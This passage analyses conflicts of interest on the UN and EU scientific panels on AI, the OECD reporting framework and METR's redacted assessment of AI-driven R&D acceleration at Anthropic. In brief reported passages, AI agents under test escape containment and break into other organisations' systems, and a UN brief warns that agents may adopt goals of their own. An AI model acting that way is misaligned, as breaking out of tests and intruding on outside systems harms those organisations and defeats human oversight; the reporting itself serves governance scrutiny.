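It is less clear what the panel gains from having company employees as members. Companies are usually involved because they hold evidence about the most capable systems. OpenAI and Anthropic have nobody on the panel. Of the three members from frontier developers, only Nickel has a biography that mentions frontier AI. Tadesse works on projects with governments and charities, and Barral specialises in medical imaging and robotics. The three can still help by explaining how large companies work and correcting other members' mistakes. But they sit as individuals on a panel that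 synthesises existing research, so they have no obvious way to bring in their employers' confidential test results.

### How many members the Oxford rule would exclude

Morse and colleagues' test would have kept all six people in the table off the expert committee. Savarese and Orús are also professors, but the test covers any current company job. Alhanai and Dramé would almost certainly fail it too. The result for Marivate, Sankowski and Ressa would depend on whether they are still paid by the companies they helped to found. The test would therefore have excluded between eight and eleven members for their business ties.

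The test also applies to government employees. It would have excluded Qinghua Lu, who works for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. It might also have excluded Wang, whose laboratory is backed by a provincial government, and Leslie Teo, who works for Singapore's national AI programme. Altogether, the test would fairly clearly have excluded nine members, and perhaps as many as 14. These counts omit professors at state universities, whom Morse and colleagues presumably didn't mean to exclude.

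Nine to 14 members out of 40 is a lot, but the comparison is a little unfair to the UN. Morse and colleagues would have allowed up to three people with outside ties in a working group of 15 to 20, or 15 to 20%. The six members with established company posts make up a similar share of the UN panel, 15%. In the Oxford design, though, those people would have written background reports, and a committee without company employees would have decided what went into the annual report. The UN panel has only one tier, so all its members help to decide. The EU's scientific panel has no such members because it bars experts with ties to AI providers.

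### Who controlled the preliminary report

The panel released its first report on 1 July 2026, in time for a UN meeting of governments in Geneva a few days later. The panel said its members served "independent of any government, company or institution" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Several members have jobs at companies, so this describes how they are supposed to behave.

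The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote its *Preliminary Report* in about three months, holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The panel had full discretion over the content, and neither governments nor the UN reviewed or approved the findings. Three United Nations University staff members helped draft the report. To protect the panel's independence, they answered to the panel on substance and to the university only for administration. Nine rapporteurs from other UN bodies also took part, but the panel doesn't say whether the same arrangement applied to them.

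These precautions are meant to prevent interference by governments and UN officials. They can do little about company influence, because company employees are among the panel members being protected.

Members make one promise that covers companies, which is not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. They make it as UN experts on mission, a legal status for people who do temporary work for the organisation. Nickel, for example, may not take instructions from Meta on what to write. The promise does not cover shares, bonuses, promotion or the wish to stay on good terms with colleagues, which are usually the reasons for worrying about a conflict of interest.

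The disclaimer at the front states that the text reflects "a broad consensus" and that members need not endorse every point. It also describes their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous". Unlike the government nominees who advise the International AI Safety Report, members have no visible way to record a dissent. A reader can't tell whether a member from a company objected to a passage, or whether the others softened one to get everyone to agree. The panel also hasn't published what counts as broad consensus, so it is unclear whether six people could have blocked a sentence.

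### What the panel wrote about companies

The panel criticizes AI companies even though some of its members work for them. It writes that companies largely design the methods for evaluating the safety of their own systems, and that government experts mainly see the test data developers choose to share. It concludes that without the kind of independent assessment that medicines and aircraft undergo, assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill". It also points out that companies set their own thresholds for when a model is too dangerous to release, without external verification, and warns that concentrated AI capacity may lead to regulatory capture.

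Many companies would have preferred to keep all of this out of a UN document. But it criticizes the industry without singling out any firm, so it does each employer little harm. A harder test would be a finding about one company's product while an employee of that company sits on the panel.

Others thought the report was too lenient on developers. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to its definition of AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". He argues that this wording leaves out the people who design and train the systems, and that official definitions have been drifting this way since 2019. The definition could matter because governments copy such language into laws and policies. But the panel devotes several pages to the few companies that build frontier models and the decisions they make in private, and Salvaggio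 quotes a passage in which it attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. He doesn't trace the wording to the members from companies, and the panel's broad consensus makes that impossible.

### Company evidence without labels

The panel cites policies and studies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Some of these citations are unavoidable, since the best source for a company's safety policy is the policy itself. The International AI Safety Report marks industry sources with an asterisk, but the panel's reference list doesn't mark them, so readers have to recognise them on their own.

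They would miss some important ones. In its section on the conditions in which AI is useful, the panel writes that AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, and has saved thousands of them from losing their sight. The screening system is Google's, and Google employees co-wrote both papers cited for the passage, one of which is about clinics in Thailand. The panel sensibly adds that the system worked because patients could get follow-up treatment, but it doesn't mention Google.

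Another passage calls for more dialogue between frontier AI developers, governments and scientists, and lists existing venues for it. These include the AI summits at Bletchley and Paris and AI Journey, a conference that Sberbank organises.

Google DeepMind and Sberbank both have employees on the panel. That doesn't mean that Barral or Neznamov wrote or requested these passages, and a panel without them might have included the same examples, since the eye-screening programme is well known. But a reader who noticed the connection would want to know who drafted and checked the passages, and the panel has not published this information.

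The panel's source for its warning about companies testing themselves is the International AI Safety Report, which appears twice in the reference list under different numbers. Officials who find the same warning in both documents may believe that two groups of experts reached it separately, but the panel was citing the report, and Bengio worked on both.

### Donors

The panel thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for financial and in-kind support. The fund is part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic work. It doesn't develop AI, so a gift from it is quite different from a gift from Google. The panel doesn't disclose how much each donor gave, what share was in kind or whether the support came with conditions.

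In September 2026 the journalist Nafeez Ahmed investigated the panel's funders in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*. He reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. It is legitimate to ask about ties to people with money in an AI company, especially when the panel is assessing that company. Such a tie is weaker than employment by the company, and it isn't evidence that a donor changed a finding. If the UN had published the members' declarations and the terms of the gifts, readers could have judged the ties for themselves.

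### The critique by Tucker, Dignum and colleagues

The most detailed criticism, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), came from researchers at Umeå University in Sweden a week after the preliminary report. Virginia Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she is unlikely to oppose the idea itself.

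Tucker and colleagues complain that the panel asks the public to trust its members as scientists but gives people few ways to check. They do not claim that companies or donors have captured the panel, but they write that naming donors is not the same as managing their influence. They also think the panel ignored its mandate to document disagreements when it presented a smooth consensus, and they ask why frontier AI and catastrophic risk get so much more attention than the harms of systems already in use. These priorities resemble the research interests of some prominent members. Tucker and colleagues do not doubt those members' integrity, but unless the panel explains how it chose its topics, readers can't tell whether the emphasis reflects the evidence or its members' interests.

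Their criticism most relevant to industry is that the panel warns that developers assess their own systems, but then relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them without explaining how it corrects for this. Their examples are benchmark scores and an estimate of how quickly AI agents are learning to complete longer tasks. Neither example is ideal, because the estimate comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Epoch AI compiled many of the scores, although OpenAI paid for the creation of one of the benchmarks, FrontierMath. The eye-screening passage would have supported their argument better, because in that case a company's own staff helped to evaluate its product.

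Tucker and colleagues make five proposals, the first three to the panel and the other two to member states and the UN secretariat.

1. Publish a method for weighing evidence, choosing priorities and reaching decisions when members disagree.
2. Publish records of the process, including meeting summaries, submissions of evidence and replies to expert feedback.
3. Show disagreements openly, with the reasons for each position and consistent language for degrees of confidence.
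4. Publish every member's declaration of interests and the amounts and conditions of all donations, and set up a standing committee on conflicts of interest with rules on recusal.
5. Pool or ring-fence the panel's funding so that no donor's money supports a particular output, and separate its scientific work from the UN office that runs its secretariat.

The fourth proposal would do the most to address company employees' conflicts of interest. Tucker and colleagues compare three existing ways of handling experts' declarations of interests. The European Medicines Agency publishes them in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps its forms confidential but has a committee review them. They prefer the first. Having to publish their finances might put off some good candidates, but the UN had more than 2,500 unsuccessful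 applicants it could turn to instead.

Recusal would be harder to arrange. An employee of Google DeepMind could leave the room during a discussion of Gemini, Google's family of models. But much of the panel's work concerns the industry as a whole, and members from companies could take part in little of it if they stepped aside whenever their employers had something at stake. A workable rule would probably bar them from working on passages about their own company or its direct competitors, and require the panel to publish who stepped aside and when.

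The second proposal, to publish the names of the people who drafted each section, should take little work because the panel presumably kept notes of its more than 60 meetings. It would answer many of the questions about company members without revealing anyone's finances.

### How the UN has responded

Neither the panel nor the UN appears to have published a direct reply to the five proposals by early December 2026. Both say in general that members serve in a personal capacity, disclose their interests and take no instructions. They add that the secretariat supports the panel without directing the science, and that the UN does not review or approve the findings.

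This answers one of the questions that Tucker and colleagues raised, because it means governments cannot filter the panel's conclusions line by line, as they do the IPCC's summaries. It only partly settles who sets the agenda, since the panel also offers to take on new tasks from member states. And it does not deal with members who have company jobs. A promise to take no instructions is a reasonable answer to the fear that a government will pressure its nominee, but an employee may share an employer's outlook without ever receiving an instruction.

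### The brief on an OpenAI incident

Company members had few occasions to judge a particular firm in the preliminary report. They had more in the panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, about an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* draws on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an independent investigation by METR and wider research. This evidence was better balanced than much of what assessments have to use. The two companies had different interests in how people understood the event, so neither could easily leave out something important that the other knew. The panel made no recommendations but reviewed how other industries, such as aviation and nuclear power,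 manage similar risks.

OpenAI probably did not welcome the findings. In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. It added that stopping the incident did not guarantee that people could keep more capable agents under control.

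No OpenAI employee sits on the panel, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest but leaves others. Google DeepMind and Meta compete with OpenAI, and Microsoft is one of its largest investors. All three have employees on the panel, which had just published an unflattering account of OpenAI's security. Those members might have wanted to make a rival look careless or to protect an investment, or they might have set their employers' interests aside. The press release does not mention whether anyone stepped aside. This is a stronger case for recusal than anything in the preliminary report, and the panel could easily have described how it handled the matter.

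The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" to coincide with the annual gathering of world leaders in New York. Oweke had noted in June that briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. Publishing quickly is useful to governments, but it leaves less time to catch slanted wording.

On the day of the launch, a journalist asked Barral about former employees of AI companies who had warned that the technology could kill everyone. One of the warnings had come from an engineer who left Google DeepMind in July. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* quoted Barral as replying that "investing in fear is not that helpful", and identified her as both a Google DeepMind executive and a panel member. Her answer suited her employer, but that need not be why she gave it. Ressa and Bengio, who don't work for AI companies, also criticised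 alarmism at the event. Bengio asked for a rational discussion that included the severity of the risks. Still, news stories tend to give a speaker's job title right after the name, which makes "personal capacity" hard to convey.

### Other routes for companies since July

The UN has also created a body where technology executives sit openly as executives. In July 2026, the UN and its telecommunications agency convened the AI for Good Global Commission, with Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, as a co-chair and Amazon's Andy Jassy as a member, Common Dreams reported. The commission doesn't write scientific assessments. Salesforce now has its chief executive on the commission and its chief scientist on the panel. The chief executive's role is easier to understand, because nobody on the commission claims to be independent of their company.

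More companies may soon deal directly with the panel. The panel issued its preliminary report without consulting widely with outside experts, but promised to do so for later work. After the September brief, Guterres encouraged experts from frontier AI laboratories and government AI safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. These experts, particularly those from OpenAI and Anthropic, could bring knowledge the current members lack. The resolution lets the panel consult them informally, and the UN has not described any requirement that they disclose their interests or any plan to publish their submissions.

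The panel plans further briefs on subjects including child safety, the environment and the effectiveness of governance. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, and governments will next discuss its findings in New York that May, according to Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures*. As of early December 2026, the panel does not appear to have published conflict-of-interest rules, a recusal procedure or its members' declarations. The current members serve until February 2029, so any rules it adopts will apply to people already appointed.

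## The EU's scientific panel on AI: no ties to AI providers

None of the 60 members of the European Union's scientific panel on AI may work for a company that supplies AI systems or models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, publishes the members' declarations of interests. The Commission can be this strict partly because it doesn't need companies to volunteer what they know, since it has had the legal power to demand information from them since August 2026.

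### Why the panel's findings have legal weight

The EU's 2024 AI Act created the panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Members help design tests of what models can do, advise on which models pose a "systemic risk", and support national authorities that ask for help. The panel works directly for a regulator, unlike the UN's committee on atomic radiation.

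The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the legal criteria for systemic risk. A majority of members must vote for it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which contains the panel's working rules, gives the AI Office two weeks to process the alert. The Office must either act, for example by demanding documents or evaluating the model, or close the alert. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Commission may also classify the model as a systemic risk. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and tampering.

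Governments can ignore a literature review without giving a reason. The AI Office can also reject an alert from the panel, but it has to make a decision, and a company that dislikes the decision can challenge it in court. Companies therefore have a reason to scrutinize the panel members' ties.

### Which ties disqualify an expert

The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) ruled out anyone who was "an employee of, or in a contractual relationship with a provider", meaning an organisation that supplies AI systems or general-purpose models. The ban applies from the day of application until the end of the two-year term. There is no cooling-off period, so an engineer could have applied immediately after leaving a company such as OpenAI.

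Under the implementing regulation, a relationship with an AI provider disqualifies an expert only if it could affect the expert's independence. This qualifier is sensible, because without it the test would exclude anyone who pays for ChatGPT, since a subscription is a contract with OpenAI. But it also leaves the Commission to decide which contracts matter.

Experts must declare many other ties, which don't automatically disqualify them.

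| Tie | Period covered | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Job or contract with an AI provider | From application to the end of the term | Disqualifies, subject to the qualifier |
| Job, consultancy, legal work or unpaid post with any organisation that has an interest in the field | Past five years | Must be declared |
| Part in such an organisation's decisions, or a vote on its scientific advisory body | Past five years | Must be declared |
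| Research support for the expert or the expert's institution | Past five years | Must be declared |
| More than €10,000 invested in one interested company, or at least 5% of its votes | Current | Must be declared |
| Patents or other intellectual property that the panel's work might affect | Current | Must be declared |
| Expert testimony or advocacy in the field | Past five years | Must be declared |
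| Relevant interests of a spouse, child or parent | No fixed period | Must be declared |

Officials review each declaration and may check it against public information such as publications. If they find a conflict, they can reject the candidate or appoint them with restrictions, such as exclusion from certain meetings, from drafting or from votes. The UN panel doesn't appear to have any such recusal procedure. The Commission publishes members' CVs and declarations while they serve, but asks search engines not to list the declarations.

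The rules have some gaps. A large shareholding in Microsoft would not automatically keep someone off the panel. Five holdings of €9,000 in different AI companies would each fall below the threshold, though they could be disclosed in answer to a final question about anything else that might undermine independence.

### The case for eliminating conflicts

Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights group, wrote to the Commission nine months before the call opened. In ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), they argued that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. They wrote that the Commission therefore could not "actively manage" conflicts of interest and had to keep conflicted experts off the panel.

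The AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the AI Office to "actively manage and prevent" potential conflicts of interest. The Commission prevents conflicts from current jobs and contracts, but manages those from grants, shares and past employment. Shrishak and Ryan were especially worried about conflicts from company money in universities, which the Commission chose to manage rather than prevent.

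They also argued that AI companies would successfully challenge decisions in court if the panel was not objectively impartial. They cited a March 2024 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice annulled the Commission's refusal to authorise D&A Pharma's drug for alcohol dependence. An expert who advised the European Medicines Agency on the application had also worked on a rival product. The Court did not require proof that the expert had been biased.

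That case involved a tie to a competitor, which makes it more useful to AI companies than the letter suggests. OpenAI, for example, could challenge a decision because one of the experts behind it had ties to Anthropic. The Commission could reply that the panel only gives advice, but that might not help, since the expert in the drug case was an adviser too. Still, a single ruling about medicines doesn't guarantee that AI companies would win. A court would have to consider how serious the tie was and how much the AI Office had relied on the expert.

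Shrishak and Ryan were less convincing about recruitment. They quoted an American official who thought truly neutral academic experts were increasingly rare, but told the Commission it would have no difficulty finding enough of them. They suggested that if it ran short, experts with conflicts of interest could join the Advisory Forum, a separate body for outside interests.

### The case for tolerating some ties

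While the Commission was choosing members, Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, argued against barring everyone with industry ties. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025), he argued that the best people in AI often have contact with industry through research grants, policy work or contracts to test models for weaknesses. He thought such ties were acceptable if enough members had none and the panel was impartial as a group.

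This view has some merit, since even the independent evaluators whom Zenner considered essential to the panel depend on developers for access. But impartiality "as a group" would be a risky standard after the D&A Pharma ruling, in which one expert's conflict of interest was enough to invalidate a decision.

Zenner objected more strongly to the national quotas. At least four-fifths of the members must come from EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and each of these countries is supposed to have one to three members. He doubted that every small country had an expert on the most advanced models, and wanted the Commission to use an exception that lets it leave a country out.

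### Who got the seats

The Commission does not seem to have struggled to fill the panel, though nobody knows how many good candidates didn't apply because of the independence test. Hundreds of people applied, according to Zenner, and on 1 June 2026 the Commission announced all 60 members, the most its rules allow. Every EU country has at least one member, including Malta and Cyprus, the two that Zenner had singled out. Eleven members come from outside the European Economic Area, one fewer than the maximum, so the quotas may have limited the choice as much as the independence test did.

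Most members work at universities and the rest at public bodies, research organisations and civil society groups, according to the European Commission. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge chairs the panel. Two of his colleagues there and two former members of the centre are also on the panel, the University of Cambridge reports. Yoshua Bengio is a member too, so he has a role in all three main international expert bodies on AI.

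Some panel members have inside knowledge of AI companies. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton used to work at OpenAI, and Karl Tuyls at Google DeepMind. They know how a frontier developer operates, though their knowledge of its models will soon be out of date. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. The independence test covers the expert's own contracts but doesn't mention contracts between a developer and the expert's employer. The Commission presumably had to decide whether such work counted as a tie to a provider, and explaining its decision would help future applicants.

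Nobody appears to have publicly disputed any of the 60 appointments to the panel. The dispute in Brussels that month was about Jim Hagemann Snabe, whom the Commission had made its special envoy for AI and who chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, a company with large interests in AI. Transparency International EU and three other groups asked the Commission to revoke his appointment (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, *TI EU and civil society groups call on Commission*, 2026). They pointed out that he had also sat on an advisory board at Google Cloud, and had suspended his membership rather than resigned.

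Snabe, a businessman, isn't on the scientific panel, but he advises Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, whose portfolio includes the office the panel serves. Bluewin's *New EU AI advisor* reports that a Commission spokesperson promised precautions against a conflict of interest but declined to describe them, citing data protection. The Commission was willing to publish the interests of the panel's 60 scientists, although they have less access to Virkkunen than Snabe does.

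### Information without company members

Companies can still present their views to the Commission, openly and as companies. Some of the Advisory Forum's 174 members come from industry, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). The panel can also hold a hearing with companies and others if at least three members ask for one, and the Commission must publish the list of participants and the conclusions.

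The EU relies on legal powers to obtain evidence that companies would rather keep private. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand technical documents, evaluate models, order corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market, as Stan noted in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission can also appoint panel members to carry out evaluations on its behalf.

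The panel cannot send a demand to a company itself. The European Commission set out the steps in the implementing regulation:

1. The member leading a task, called the rapporteur, gets the support of at least a third of the panel, or 20 members.
2. The rapporteur shows that the task is impossible without the information and that the request covers no more than necessary.
3. The AI Office weighs the request against the company's trade secrets and decides within two weeks. If it refuses, it must give reasons.
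4. If it agrees, the Commission sends the demand to the company.
5. The rapporteur and up to two contributors can read the reply for a limited time, under secure conditions.

This is a trusted intermediary with legal powers, and it protects trade secrets. But if the panel votes on an alert that rests on such a reply, as many as 57 members will have to trust three colleagues about what the reply contains. The public may see even less, because the Commission can withhold opinions that would reveal confidential business information.

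The panel also depends heavily on the Commission, which appoints the members and the chair, helps to run the secretariat and decides whether to pursue a request. An EU official who wanted to avoid a dispute with an American company would have several chances to slow the panel down. The UN panel is more independent of the institution that created it.

Compulsion does fix one weakness of voluntary reporting, that a company can choose what to leave out. The AI Office can fine a company for an incomplete reply, a power that the academics who received an incomplete dataset from Meta did not have. Officials still have to know what to ask for, and former employees and outside testers are likely to be most useful in helping them work that out.

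### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set asked about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but the Mondaq article treats such requests as legally binding. The Commission did not name the recipients.

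The panel held a special meeting on 9 October, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. Its members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to the two developers, so experts who do not work for AI companies were able to ask about incidents inside the developers' own laboratories. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since.

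The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026), one day after the panel's first in-person meeting. The Commission has not announced whether any panel members will read them. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Officially, it was still assessing the replies. It had not fined anyone under these powers, and the panel does not appear to have issued a qualified alert.

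Some lawyers argue that the AI Act covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told journalists the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but would if a model escaped and affected the European market. The dispute matters for the panel because developers often keep their strongest models in-house for months. If the courts agree with the lawyers, the Commission may be unable to compel answers about those models, and the panel would have to rely on what the companies chose to share.

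## Company data: the OECD reporting framework and METR's review of Anthropic

Unlike the EU's AI Office, most assessment bodies cannot compel companies to hand over data, so they depend on what companies volunteer. They can use a company's evidence without giving the company a say in the conclusions, but only if someone outside the company can check that evidence. In two of the main attempts so far, outsiders can check little of it. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, publishes companies' answers to a questionnaire without auditing them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined confidential data at Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026, and Anthropic then removed most of the key evidence from the published report.

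### What a trusted intermediary would do

In 2024, Pouget and colleagues proposed a trusted intermediary that would collect company data for scientists in general, rather than for one report. Assessment writers would no longer have to negotiate access for each report, and companies would share information in a more consistent form. The intermediary would filter, aggregate or anonymise sensitive data before publishing anything. It would also need guidelines on how it may use the data, since companies would otherwise have little reason to trust it.

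Pouget and colleagues leave open who would run it. Other industries have public intermediaries as well as non-profit ones that companies set up together. For AI, Pouget and colleagues think government AI safety institutes are well placed, but they point out that an institute with regulatory powers may have a different relationship with companies. Developers will presumably volunteer less information to an organisation that can fine them.

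The paper mentions two ways to get companies to report accurately, a legal duty to report and a safe harbour. A safe harbour protects a company from some of the legal consequences of what it discloses. This gives the company less reason to hide a dangerous flaw, but it doesn't discourage exaggeration of what a product can do. A duty to report covers both cases, provided that somebody can tell when a report is wrong. One participant in the workshop behind the paper said that companies were interested in such an arrangement, but this is weak evidence that they are.

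Aggregation would also work less well for AI than for an industry with hundreds of producers. If an intermediary published the average of two companies' figures, each company could work out the other's figure from its own. Including more companies makes this harder but hides the differences between them, and assessors often want to know about the most advanced developer.

### The OECD's questionnaire

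In 2023 the G7 countries published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, as part of what they called the Hiroshima process. The OECD turned the code into a reporting framework, which it was still piloting when Pouget and colleagues wrote, and launched it in February 2025. It asks companies for written answers on seven subjects:

- how they identify and evaluate risks
- how they manage those risks and secure their systems
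- what they publish about their models
- how they govern themselves and respond to incidents
- how they label AI-generated content
- what safety research they fund
- how their work serves wider human interests

Twenty organisations answered in the first round, and the OECD published their answers in April 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, several large Japanese companies such as Fujitsu and NTT, and some much smaller firms. In an analysis that September, the OECD found that the organisations evaluated risks in many different ways, that large technology companies tended to have more developed practices, and that tools for tracing AI-generated content were still at an early stage.

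These answers are good evidence of what a company says its policy is, but weak evidence that the company follows the policy and even weaker evidence that the policy works. The company also decides how much detail to give, so a short answer could mean that it does little or that its lawyers were cautious.

An outside index gives a better idea of what companies leave out. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and how people use their flagship models and the effects of that use. They more often published tests of capabilities and risks, but usually without enough detail to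 reproduce them. Assessors need all of this information, and a questionnaire about policies provides very little of it.

### METR's access to Anthropic

METR, a non-profit, already works somewhat like a trusted intermediary. The rival companies Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Only the researchers directly involved may see the most sensitive material, such as the capabilities of unreleased models, and they refer to it by code names.

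METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It is funded by donations, and its *Updates* page reports about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026. But AI companies have given it free use of their models, which it relies on for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It also needs their permission to access internal information. That gives METR some reason to stay on good terms with them, although a reputation for going easy on developers would probably harm it more than losing their goodwill.

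From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. This matters to governments because faster development would leave them less time to prepare for each new model. METR published the result on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what Anthropic provided. ("RSI" means recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR received test scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, historical data on training efficiency, and figures on computing power, staffing, code output and spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive and excluded some topics from the interviews.

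Anthropic supplied data, and two of its researchers, whom METR considered the company's best informed on the subject, also met frequently with METR's staff, carried out analysis and gave feedback. METR could hardly have understood the data without this help, but it gave the company some part in interpreting the evidence.

### The headline estimate

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

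METR then judged more broadly that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, an estimate that was also very uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

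The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees in informal Slack polls rated themselves about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model as without AI. According to Infobae, METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees answered with little thought and because faster individuals don't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

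METR's estimate could be too high because the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could be too low if automating more research tasks is already speeding up progress further.

### What a reader can check after the redactions

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say whether they depended on missing material. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, the German version of the report's opening on uncutnews, shows that METR also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

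METR's argument has five steps, and readers can check some of them much better than others.

1. Anthropic's released models improved at a certain rate. Readers can check this approximately, because anyone can pay to use the models and test them.
2. Its unreleased models improved faster. The public report shows their scores, so a reader can redraw the trend line, but nobody outside can repeat the tests without the models. These scores make a difference. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR got 1.9 because it included newer models.
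3. Faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. To confirm this, a reader would need Anthropic's internal figures on compute.
4. AI caused most of it. Readers know what kinds of evidence METR saw but cannot weigh that evidence themselves. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and its own staff disagreed about it.
5. METR saw no major bottleneck that would hold back further progress over the next 12 months. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz. METR changed its mind about them several times as more details arrived, so it isn't confident in this conclusion either.

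Governments probably care most about the last two steps, since these bear on whether progress will keep accelerating, but readers can check these steps least. METR concedes that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than it should. An assessment could reasonably cite the figure of 1.9, with its interval, as METR's calculation from company data. It should present the 80% as METR's opinion and tell readers that Anthropic withheld much of the evidence behind it. Confidential company studies of the weedkiller glyphosate have caused a similar dispute.

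### Anthropic's reasons for redacting

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that an exact account of what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was studying.

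The second reason is serious, because if Anthropic has found ways to make AI research twice as fast, publishing them could well make the problem worse. However, Anthropic can give both reasons for the same redaction, and an outsider can't tell whether publishing the redacted passage would have endangered the public or only helped a competitor. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares on the stock market at the time.

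Readers can't tell whether the redactions made Anthropic look better, because they can't see the missing evidence. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that this evidence makes a stronger case for acceleration than the published evidence does. If so, it would worry people who fear rapid progress but might please investors.

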